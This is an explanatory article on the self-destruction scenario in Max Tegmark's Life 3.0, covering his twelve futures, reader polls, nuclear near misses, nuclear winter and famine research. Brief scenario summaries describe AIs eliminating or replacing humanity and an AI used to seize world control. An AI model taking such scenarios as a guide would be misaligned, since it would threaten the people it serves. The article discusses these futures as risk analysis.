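# Tegmark's self-destruction scenario in Life 3.0

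## The twelve scenarios in Life 3.0 and the survey of its readers

The self-destruction scenario is the last of twelve scenarios for humanity's long-term future that Max Tegmark lists in *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about artificial intelligence. In it, people never build a machine that far outthinks them because they first wipe themselves out by other means, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It is the only one of the twelve in which no humans survive and no thinking machines replace them.

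Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has studied subjects from cosmology to the physics of intelligence. When the book came out in 2017, he was also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he had co-founded, according to the institute's *August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017). FLI is a think tank founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, and it works on both AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear war is one of the main causes of self-destruction in Tegmark's scenario, and he was campaigning against it the year the book came out. That year, FLI gathered the signatures of more than 3,700 scientists for a letter backing the United Nations talks on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. In his message for FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), Tegmark warned of a global system in which nuclear war comes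 about through miscalculation, error or terror "if we merely wait long enough".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. Tegmark thinks AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence, because a machine able to do the work of AI researchers could improve its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

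The twelve scenarios fill the book's fifth chapter, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", and each describes a way the millennia after the race to AGI could go. Tegmark offers them as options to choose from, not as a forecast, and admits that the list is incomplete. At the end of the previous chapter he calls "what will happen?" a trick question, because the people who build the machines have great influence over the answer, and he proposes asking what *should* happen instead. He opens the fifth chapter with seven questions for the reader, starting with "Do you want there to be superintelligence?", and suggests jotting down answers and revisiting them after reading on.

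Almost nobody would choose the self-destruction scenario. Tegmark includes it because the earlier scenarios deal with problems that future technology might cause, and he wants readers to also consider the problems that a lack of that technology might cause. Even if a reader concludes from the other eleven scenarios that it is safest never to build superintelligence, that choice would not guarantee a safe future.

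### What counts as self-destruction

In the book's summary table, Tegmark defines the scenario as one in which nobody ever creates superintelligence because humanity drives itself extinct "by other means", such as nuclear or biotech mayhem made worse by a climate crisis. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a one-page summary on FLI's website, uses the same wording. The scenario therefore requires that every human dies and that nobody has built a superintelligence before that happens.

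The second condition separates self-destruction from the scenario in which an AI takes over and kills everyone, but AI can still play a part. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), a map of where AI might lead, has a branch called "Misuse Doom", in which an AI ends the world by doing what its operator asks. A terrorist group might use it to design a bioweapon, or a legitimate laboratory might accidentally start a pandemic because AI had let it run many more risky experiments at once. Borretti thinks this could probably happen today, and he places the branch before the question of whether anyone reaches superintelligence. By Tegmark's definition, this would be self-destruction if it killed everyone and the AI fell short of superintelligence. The scenario doesn't require AI, since a war without it would also qualify, so some popular summaries of the book are wrong to give a badly designed AI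 as the cause.

The grid below sorts all twelve scenarios by whether humans still exist at the end and whether a superintelligence does. Tegmark's own arrangement differs in ways discussed later.

| | Superintelligence exists | No superintelligence exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exist** | Libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, gatekeeper, protector god, enslaved god, zookeeper | Egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion |
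| **Humans are extinct** | Conquerors, descendants | Self-destruction |

The six scenarios in the first cell differ mostly in who holds power over whom. In the libertarian utopia, property rights keep the peace between superintelligences, ordinary humans, cyborgs and "uploads" (human minds running as software), and the Earth has separate zones for machines, for humans and for a mixture. The benevolent dictator is an AI that openly runs society under strict rules, which most people accept. The protector god intervenes only to the extent that people can still feel they control their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many doubt it exists. The gatekeeper aims only to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence, and otherwise interferes as little as it can. In the enslaved god scenario, humans confine the AI and use it to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill depending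 on who controls it. The zookeeper keeps some unhappy humans around, much as people keep pandas.

Three scenarios have people but no superintelligence. In the egalitarian utopia, people have abolished property and guaranteed everyone an income, so nobody has much incentive to build superintelligence. In "1984", a human-led worldwide surveillance state bans the relevant research and enforces the ban for millennia. In reversion, people return to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish.

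In the other two scenarios without humans, AIs succeed them. In the conquerors scenario, AIs get rid of humanity because they see it as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In the descendants scenario, AIs replace humanity gently. Every human gets an adorable robot child to raise, and the human population dwindles over the generations while people feel fairly well treated. Tegmark remarks that the two scenarios are nearly the same over the billions of years ahead. They differ in how the last generations of humans feel about their lives and about what comes next.

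That leaves self-destruction by itself in the fourth cell. Tegmark's summary at the end of the chapter also sets it apart, though he sorts the scenarios differently, into three groups. In the first, superintelligence coexists peacefully with humans, either because they force it to or because it wants to. In the second, an AI, a human state, deliberate forgetting, or a lack of incentive prevents superintelligence. In the third, humanity goes extinct and is replaced either by AIs or, in the self-destruction scenario, "by nothing", as Tegmark puts it.

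Two of Tegmark's placements look odd when the two arrangements are compared. He files the gatekeeper under prevention because its job is to prevent rivals, although it is itself a superintelligence living alongside humans. He also files self-destruction under extinction, although it prevents superintelligence more thoroughly than anything in his second group. That seems the right choice, since everyone dying matters more to most people than a machine never being built. McGill (2026), in *Authorship After the Threshold*, an essay on the twelve scenarios, instead groups self-destruction with 1984 and reversion as three "escape fantasies" in which people try to stop the clock. But nobody in Tegmark's scenario is trying to stop anything, and McGill more or less concedes this a few lines later when he writes that self-destruction is not a strategy and is what happens when the others fail.

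The grid has its own weakness, which is that it records how a scenario ends but not what led to it. A superintelligence that killed all humans and later broke down would leave the world as empty as a nuclear war with no survivors would. The first case would still belong under conquerors, because self-destruction requires that superintelligence *never* existed.

### Why a collapse with survivors is something else

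The path to reversion is much grimmer in the chapter's longer account than in the summary table, which makes it sound like a peaceful return to farming. The longer account starts with a superintelligence already in existence. This is Prometheus, the AI from the book's opening story, which its creators, the Omegas, have used to take over the world. A propaganda campaign romanticises the farming life of 1,500 years ago. Then an engineered pandemic, which the rulers blame on terrorists, cuts the Earth's population to about 100 million. They have secretly targeted it so that nobody with any knowledge of science or technology survives. Robots empty and raze the cities, remove the factories, power lines and paved roads, and teach the survivors to farm, fish and hunt with early medieval tools. Once the old knowledge is gone, the robots dismantle one another, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys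 the last of them along with Prometheus.

The world had roughly 7.5 billion people when the book came out, so a plague that leaves 100 million alive kills almost 99% of them. That death toll is close to that of self-destruction, and the two scenarios share a weapon. But the plague scenario meets neither condition for self-destruction, because some people survive and somebody had already built a superintelligence.

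If an ordinary war or laboratory accident, rather than Prometheus, left the same 100 million people in the same ruins, the first condition would still fail. The second would be undecided, because the survivors might rebuild and eventually create superintelligence. Tegmark expects that they would rebuild. His reversion scenario gives humanity a bit more than a thousand years, and he doubts that anyone could prolong it indefinitely without humanity "either going high-tech or going extinct". As a precedent, he notes that Europe largely forgot some Roman technology for about a millennium and then recovered it. The survivors of a collapse might therefore resume the race to AGI, which could lead to any of the other eleven scenarios. They might also die out first, for example from an asteroid, against which a low-tech society has no defence.

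In discussing the conquerors scenario, Tegmark also gives a moral reason for drawing the line at the last human. He argues that "from a cosmic perspective" the death of 100% of people would be more than 10% worse than the death of 90%, because extinction also takes away everyone who would have lived afterwards, perhaps for billions of years and on an enormous number of planets. He grants that it may seem less terrible to followers of religions that put little weight on such futures and expect people to go to heaven anyway. If his argument is right, the loss rises sharply when the last people die, rather than growing smoothly with the death toll.

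A nuclear war that killed nine people in ten would be the worst event in history, but it would not count as self-destruction, because the scenario requires human extinction. Anyone who argues that the scenario is likely has to explain how the last few per cent would die, since they would live in places that no bomb hit and depend least on trade and electricity.

*60+ Possible Futures*, a list on the web forum LessWrong whose compiler names FLI's scenarios as an inspiration, draws the boundary in nearly the same place. It has a category for futures without AGI "because we go extinct in another way". The closest match is "Destruction by humanity", in which humans cause their own extinction through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, nanotechnology, narrow AI or climate change. The compiler counts collapses with survivors separately, as humanity taking a different path. In "Distraction", a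 nuclear war or an economic collapse makes AGI research unfeasible, and in "Forgotten knowledge", humanity loses most of what it knows, recovers slowly, and by chance never rediscovers computing.

The LessWrong list has a separate entry, "Destruction by nature", for a meteor or a supervolcano. Tegmark instead opens his section on self-destruction with natural disasters, although his one-line definition is about humanity driving itself extinct. He writes that the simplest way for humanity to end is to "just wait", since without much better technology some natural disaster will wipe it out within a billion years. Calling that *self*-destruction is a stretch, unless the point is that people could have developed the means to prevent it and did not.

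A second difference is that the compiler's threshold is AGI, while Tegmark's is superintelligence. If a company built AGI and a nuclear war killed everybody a year later, before AI had advanced any further, that would satisfy both of Tegmark's conditions. It would have no obvious place on the LessWrong list, where humans who destroy themselves do so before they can build AGI, and where the deaths in the section on futures *with* AGI nearly all come from the AGI itself or from somebody using it. The more gradual the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, the more time there is for such a case to occur.

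### The reader survey and the 2025 poll

Tegmark wrote the list to get people to choose among the scenarios, so he also surveyed them. His *Superintelligence survey* (2017) went up on FLI's website in mid-August, about a week before the book went on sale. It asks when, if ever, AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether that would be a good thing. It also asks whether people want superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrives, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious or a "zombie" that only pretends to be. Other questions ask what a future civilisation should strive for and whether life should spread into the cosmos. The last part asks which of the twelve scenarios people prefer.

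The results page covers the first 14,866 respondents. FLI's annual report for 2017 says the survey drew more than 50,000 people, but that figure appears in a passage about website traffic, so it may well count visitors, many of whom never answered.

The survey's respondents were self-selected. The book directed its readers to the survey, the newsletter invited its subscribers, and anyone else who found the page could take part. People who read a book about superintelligence, or follow an institute concerned about it, are not a representative sample of the public, and having 14,866 respondents rather than 500 does not change that. The invitation is also on the same page as the results, so visitors could see how others had answered before responding.

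FLI showed the breakdown of readers' preferred futures in charts, which it promised to keep updating. No written figures have turned up for the shares of the twelve scenarios, so the survey provides no evidence of how many readers chose self-destruction. That number would be less informative than it sounds, because the question asks which future people would like. Hardly anybody hopes for self-destruction, so it would be more useful to know how likely readers thought it was, which this question does not measure.

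While writing the book, Tegmark tried the scenarios out on a smaller group, his friends and colleagues, and found, to his amusement, "no consensus whatsoever". They agreed only that the choices were subtler than they first looked. People who liked a given scenario tended to find something in it that bothered them. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from one physicist's social circle, but it fits the list of scenarios. In every future with superintelligence, people must place some trust in the machine or its owners, and in the futures without it, they lose freedom, technology or everything.

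Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute put some related questions to a broader group. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers a national survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In the survey, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. On "expert-level" AI, a step below, 17% said never and another 40% wanted a halt until it is safe and controllable. About half expected superhuman AI within five years.

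This poll is better evidence about public opinion than the reader survey, because the respondents did not come to it through Tegmark's book. But FLI campaigns for strict rules on AI, and the pollsters explained the key terms to participants beforehand, so the wording of those explanations may have affected some of the answers. More importantly, the poll was about a different choice. Tegmark's readers could pick an end state thousands of years off, while the Americans were saying how fast AI development should go and on what conditions. The two sets of answers therefore cannot confirm or contradict each other, and it would be a mistake to present them as a trend from 2017 to 2025.

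The poll's published findings also don't cover the risk in the self-destruction scenario, that humanity might destroy itself other than through AI while it waits to develop advanced AI. FLI had participants rate reasons against developing advanced AI, and those with the most support concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The main reasons in favour were solving big social and scientific problems and creating abundance. Someone in the 64% could reasonably worry about self-destruction too, but the poll doesn't show how many do.

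### The list's second life in 2026

Most people who came across the twelve scenarios in 2026 probably did not get them from the book. On 29 March the YouTube channel Species | Documenting AGI released a video titled "MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI". The channel makes explainers that emphasize worst-case outcomes, according to *Species*, Social Discovery's profile of it. McGill, who credits Tegmark and the book properly, calls the video widely circulated and describes its format as an iceberg, going down from the familiar (nuclear self-destruction) to the exotic (humans in a superintelligence's zoo).

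The title misled later coverage. The scenarios came from a trade book that one MIT professor had written nine years earlier, not from MIT as an institution. But in April a blog post, Bright Shiny Objects' *MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI*, credited the video to "experts from MIT". In May, Blaze Media's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026), from the conservative outlet BlazeTV, went further and claimed that the university itself had "identified 12 possible future outcomes".

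The list had also changed by then. The BlazeTV host Pat Gray read out twelve items, seven of which still carry Tegmark's names. In Gray's version, an AI creates the surveillance state of "1984", which humans create in Tegmark's book. The new items include a "boredom scenario", in which AI does everything so well that people lose their sense of purpose, and an "oops scenario", in which people lose control of something they cannot understand. Reversion and self-destruction are missing, and in every scenario on Gray's list where humanity dies out, an AI kills it.

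## Tegmark's 2017 account of how humanity could destroy itself

The slowest of Tegmark's routes to extinction is to "just wait" for a natural disaster that today's technology could not prevent. The Sun is gradually getting hotter, and in about a billion years it will boil off the oceans. Long before that, he expects asteroids to hit Earth and supervolcanoes to block out the Sun for a year at a time.

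This is hard to dispute, but it has little bearing on the next few centuries, or even on the 10,000 years in the chapter's title. Humans have lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for roughly 300,000 years, so the chance that one of them ends the species in any given 10,000 years is probably small. The point is also a stronger argument against giving up technology in general than against giving up superintelligence, because people might well learn to deflect an asteroid without superintelligence.

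The faster ways humanity could destroy itself involve what Tegmark calls "collective stupidity". Almost nobody wants omnicide, the killing of all humans by humans, but he argues that error and incentives could still cause it. People miscalculate, misunderstand each other and bungle things, and history is full of wars and accidents that in hindsight hardly anyone wanted. People can also each act sensibly from their own point of view and still bring about a result that is terrible for all of them. On this problem, Tegmark points to game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, and recommends "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

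The standard example is an arms race between two countries, each deciding whether to build more weapons. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and do not come from the book. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

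The trap can hold even when both governments know that their standoff could lead to an accidental war. Suppose that when both are armed, there is a 0.1% chance each year of a war with a payoff of −100 for each. The expected payoff from arming against an armed rival falls from 2 to about 1.9, which is still better than the 1 from holding back alone. With these numbers, the risk would have to reach about 1% a year before either country would want to disarm by itself, and even that assumes that disarming alone would remove the danger. Real countries play the game repeatedly and can reward each other's restraint, so they may be able to escape the trap. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, started cutting their stockpiles in the 1980s.

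### The near misses

Tegmark's main example is nuclear war, which he considers the greatest risk that current technology allows. No reasonable leader wants one, but Tegmark argues that it could start by accident and that people have so far relied on luck to avoid it. He lists things that have gone wrong, including computer faults, power failures, navigation errors, a bomber crash and an exploding satellite.

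One alarm reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Military computers indicated that the Soviet Union had launched 2,200 missiles. By his own account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend nuclear retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning system.

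Tegmark gives special credit to two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, without whom he thinks there might already have been a global nuclear war. Arkhipov was aboard the submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo, and American ships and aircraft were hunting it. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group at George Washington University, has collected testimony about what happened when B-59 surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and guns firing. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, the brigade's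 chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called the captain back and calmed him down. Nobody passed the order on to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The evidence for this is weaker than the popular story suggests. None of the men who described the order had witnessed the exchange on the tower. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov did not mention his own role and spoke of an attack only as something the captain could have ordered. If the other men are right, the blocked stairway also helped, which fits Tegmark's view that people have relied on luck. Even so, firing a torpedo at American warships would have started an escalation, but not immediately a global war.

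Petrov's case is better documented and was probably less dangerous. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported five missiles launched from the United States. Relations were very tense because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve more missiles. Tegmark (2015), in a talk on nuclear war, said that Petrov broke protocol by not passing the alarm to his superiors.

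Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a less dramatic account. The alarm apparently went up the whole chain of command automatically, and Petrov's assessment followed it. More importantly, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching anything. The leadership would at most have responded to the alarm by sending a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely". He also casts doubt on the story in Tegmark's earlier essay *Accidental Nuclear War* (2009) that Boris Yeltsin came within minutes of ordering a nuclear strike in 1995 because of a Norwegian research rocket. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated Yeltsin's nuclear terminal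 that day.

Podvig still thinks the danger was real. He describes other false alarms, including one in 1978 when a commander, while showing a visiting official a radar site, ran training data that looked like a missile attack from China. He says no procedure can rule out an accident, and he notes that Russian doctrine now mentions launching on warning, before any bomb has gone off. But if the Soviet system was designed to wait out false alarms, its many false alarms are weaker evidence of a high risk of war than Tegmark takes them to be.

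### The arithmetic of waiting

From this track record, Tegmark concludes that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war, the chance of one in any given year, is very unlikely to be as low as one in a thousand. He then works out what even that figure would mean over 10,000 years. The chance of getting through one year without such a war would be 0.999. If every year carries the same risk, independently of the others, the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one war is therefore

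1 − 0.999^*n*

and for *n* = 10,000 this comes to about 99.995%.

That number mostly reflects the length of the period. The same annual risk gives about 3% over 30 years and 9.5% over 100. In his 2015 talk, Tegmark mentioned guesses of 0.01% and 1% for the annual chance that humanity wipes itself out. The table below applies the same range to accidental nuclear war.

| Annual probability | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
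|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |

Tegmark's own estimate has been well above the figure in the book, which he gives only as a lower limit. In 2009 he put the chance of an accidental war between two superpowers in his lifetime at about 30%, or roughly 0.9% a year if he expected to live another 40 years.

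The absence of a nuclear war so far is weak evidence about which row is right. The chance of getting through 70 years without an accidental war would be 93% with an annual risk of 0.1%, and still about 50% with an annual risk of 1%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the near misses and how close they came to war.

The result also depends on whether the risk stays constant. Tegmark makes his figure conditional on people keeping up their "present behavior", but human behaviour has never stayed the same for 10,000 years. In the 2015 talk, he compared the annual probability to a knob that people turned down after 1990 and may have turned up again since. The years aren't independent either. A crisis can carry over from one year to the next, and a scare can lead to new precautions, as when Norway changed how it announces rocket launches after the 1995 incident. If the risk started at 0.1%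 a year and halved every century, the chance of *ever* having an accidental nuclear war would be only about 18%. If tensions grew instead, 0.1% would be too low. The calculation is a poor forecast, but it correctly shows that a small annual risk eventually becomes a near certainty if nobody ever reduces it.

The 10,000-year figure also applies only if no one builds superintelligence for 10,000 years, since self-destruction has to happen before anyone does. If superintelligence were 30 years away, the relevant number in the middle row would be 3%.

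### From nuclear war to extinction

According to Tegmark, governments built up their nuclear arsenals before anyone had carefully studied what the weapons would do. Officials underestimated the danger of radiation, and victims of uranium handling and nuclear tests in the United States alone have received over $2 billion in compensation. Researchers later found that a hydrogen bomb detonated hundreds of kilometres up would create an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable power grids and electronics over a vast area. The pulse would kill people even far from any blast, because water supplies depend mostly on electricity and people can die after three or four days without water.

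The third discovery, nuclear winter, came about four decades into the nuclear age. Smoke from either side's burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, spread around the globe and block enough sunlight to cool the Earth for years. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, credit three research groups with the early work and describe a collapse of farming that threatened to starve most of the world's population.

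Tegmark takes his figures from Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), who simulated the ten years after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of smoke. In much of the main farmland of the United States, Europe, Russia and China, the first two summers were about 20°C colder than normal, and in parts of Russia they were 35°C colder. Tegmark adds that about half of this cooling remained a decade later. The cooling lasted longer than in older studies because the model covered the atmosphere up to 80 km, and the simulated smoke rose into the middle and upper stratosphere and stayed there for years. Summers near freezing would end most food production. Tegmark acknowledges great uncertainty about how much smoke a war would produce and how high it would rise.

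He also grants that most scientists expect some people to survive, even if a global nuclear war killed 90% of humanity. This leaves a large gap in the argument, because a near certainty of war is not a near certainty of extinction. Suppose that one accidental nuclear war in 100 would kill everyone. With an annual probability of war of 0.1%, the annual probability of extinction would be 0.001%, and the chance of extinction over 10,000 years would be

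1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Even this result assumes that after each war that doesn't cause extinction, the survivors rebuild, rearm and face the same risk again, so that there would be about ten wars in 10,000 years. If the first war permanently ended the nuclear age, the chance of extinction would be only about 1%. The result depends almost entirely on the share of wars that would kill everyone, for which Tegmark gives no figure.

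Tegmark instead argues from past surprises. Experts overlooked radiation, the electromagnetic pulse and nuclear winter, so the worst effect of a nuclear war may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Collapsing infrastructure, cold and armed gangs could also combine with new pandemics or failing ecosystems in ways that are very hard to foresee. He concludes that the chance of extinction from a nuclear war tomorrow "isn't large", but that nobody can confidently call it zero. This modest claim seems right. But his examples are all surprises that made nuclear war look worse, and a list chosen that way can't show how likely the next surprise is to kill everyone.

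### Weapons that would leave no survivors

Tegmark argues that omnicide becomes more likely if countries build weapons designed to cause it. One such weapon is a doomsday device, a machine that automatically kills all of humanity if anyone attacks its owner. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American think tank RAND, introduced the idea in 1960, and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* made it famous. In theory it is the perfect deterrent, since no sane enemy would attack a country that had one. It would also be cheaper than an ordinary nuclear arsenal, because its bombs could stay in the owner's country and would need no missiles.

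The best-known candidate, the cobalt bomb, is older than Kahn's concept. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard argued that hydrogen bombs surrounded by cobalt could spread enough radioactive dust around the world to kill everyone. According to the historian P. D. Smith, Szilard meant this as a dramatic warning about the arms race. Tegmark adds that media reports suggest someone is now building cobalt bombs for the first time. He probably meant the reports that followed the November 2015 leak of a Russian slide showing an underwater drone meant to contaminate large zones with radiation. Some observers inferred that the drone would carry a cobalt bomb, but Geist (2016), in *Would Russia’s undersea “doomsday drone” carry a cobalt bomb?*, calls such a bomb a "conjectural device". Contaminating a zone is also a much smaller aim than killing everyone.

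Soviet planners considered automatic retaliation in a scheme known as the Dead Hand. A reserve command post would have ordered a launch by itself after detecting nuclear explosions and losing contact with the leadership. According to Podvig, the idea never won enough support among Soviet leaders, and the system never operated that way. The Dead Hand would have struck back at the attacker, so it was not a doomsday device in Kahn's sense. A government that built a true doomsday device would risk killing its own citizens in a false alarm. The near misses are a strong reason not to build one, but Tegmark's argument holds if even one government does.

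Tegmark also suggests that people might one day discover how to make a biological doomsday device, an engineered germ that infects nearly everyone before they can respond. He argues that even a germ that could not kill everyone might appeal to a military, because combining it with nuclear and other weapons would make the threat more frightening.

The last route uses drones. In an earlier chapter, part of which Gizmodo published, Tegmark raises the argument that if nuclear weapons deter war, even more horrifying AI weapons might end it forever. In his drone scenario, that kind of deterrence fails. A superpower builds billions of bumblebee-sized attack drones designed to kill everyone except its own citizens and allies, whom the drones recognise by a radio tag worn on a bracelet or under the skin. A rival superpower responds by building the same thing with its own tags. When war breaks out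 by accident, each side's drones kill everyone who lacks that side's tag. Nobody wears both tags, so everyone dies, including remote tribes with no part in the conflict.

Of all Tegmark's routes, this one deals most directly with the people whom bombs and famine would miss, because the drones would search for them. But it makes the odd assumption that the superpowers would also send drones into neutral countries, where neither gains anything by killing people. If both confined their drones to enemy territory, people in neutral countries would survive. The drones would also have to reach every inhabited place on Earth and keep working while the countries that built them were collapsing.

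The drones wouldn't need to be very intelligent, and Tegmark calls them "relatively dumb". The "other means" in his definition of self-destruction therefore include narrow AI, which can do only a limited range of tasks. In the section on self-destruction, Tegmark never explains how the climate crisis in the book's summary table would fuel a war or a pandemic, and the only climate change he describes in any detail is the cooling caused by smoke.

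## Evidence since 2017 on whether these routes could kill everyone

Research published since *Life 3.0* supports Tegmark on how many people a nuclear war could kill, but gives little reason to think one would kill everyone. An engineered pandemic now looks like the more plausible route to extinction, though there is less public evidence about it. Mass death, or even a worldwide collapse with survivors, would not be self-destruction in Tegmark's sense.

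### Where the smoke goes

Nuclear winter starts with burning cities. A nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings over a wide area, and the fires may merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives a column of hot smoke upwards. The effect on climate depends mostly on how high the soot rises. Rain and snow soon wash soot out of the lower atmosphere, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up and has no rain and little vertical mixing. Sunlight heats the black particles, which lifts them further. The smoke cools the ground, reduces rainfall and shortens growing seasons.

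Observations of forest fires have confirmed part of this chain. Smoke from large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, rose further as the sun warmed it and stayed there for months. But it contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest war that researchers usually model produces 5 million tonnes.

That war is between India and Pakistan, and each side explodes fifty bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that the soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 km, so the weather soon removed it. The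 team found no nuclear winter, and the significant effects on global temperature lasted five years at most.

But when the same researchers simulated 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at an altitude of 9 to 13 km, they got about as much cooling as the earlier studies had. The two sides therefore mostly agree on how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree on how much would get there. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, likewise traces their opposite conclusions to the amount of soot and the kind of fire.

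Robock, whose 2007 simulations Tegmark used, and several colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled the wrong kind of fire. The simulated district resembled an Atlanta suburb around a country club, with much less to burn than a dense city. The critics also thought that the winds were too strong and the 40-minute simulation was too short. The simulation also left out latent heat, which water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud and which helps push smoke upwards.

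In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers added simulations with a range of fuel loads and defended the winds they had used and the short length of their run. They agreed that latent heat needed more research. They also conceded that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where most buildings are concrete.

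The physics now supports the critics on latent heat. To reach the stratosphere in the tropics, a column of dry smoke would have to be about 60°C warmer than the surrounding air at a height of 1 km. In 2022 simulations, dry columns were at most about 30°C warmer, while moist columns reached the stratosphere.

Whether the fires burn dense city centres or suburbs may explain much of the remaining disagreement. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) modelled the same war with moisture included. According to ZME Science, it found that global surface temperatures would fall by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but that fires in suburbs would have little or no effect.

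Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that the dispute has followed institutional interests since the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally warned of severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. Wagman's study does not fit this pattern well, because his team worked at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, and still found substantial cooling in some cases.

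The US Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The panel did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the harvest, and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. As Ross notes, the panel mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, also call the behaviour of fires after an attack a key unknown. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

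### How many people would survive the famine

Even the simulations with the most soot leave many survivors, so this dispute matters less for extinction than it might seem. In 2022 Xia, Robock and other researchers combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food people would have after six wars. The first five in the table are between India and Pakistan. In the last, Russia fights the United States and its allies, and China is also attacked.

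| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons exploded | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
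| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. Each country then gives enough food to as many people as it can, and everyone else starves. In the largest war, the air over farmland cools by up to 14.8°C, and three to four years later crops yield about 90% fewer calories than normal. In a later version of the calculation, Robock, Xia and Mian estimated that famine after such a war would kill about 6 billion people.

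Even that many deaths would not be extinction. The 2022 study used the world population of 2010, about 6.7 billion. Subtracting the 5.3 billion people without food and the 360 million direct deaths leaves about 1 billion. More of these survivors could die in the following two years, when harvests would be even worse, but some countries would do much better than average. Australia, for example, relies heavily on wheat, and in the simulations wheat grows there almost as well as before, or better. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries.

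The real toll could be higher, because the models leave out fallout, extra ultraviolet radiation and the loss of fuel, fertiliser, transport and public order. A country with enough food could still collapse if it lost its imports or could not cope with the refugees. The toll could also be lower, because the models leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. The 150 million tonnes of soot is also an assumption, based on a war with 4,400 explosions, while the largest of the National Academies panel's four scenarios has 2,000 warheads.

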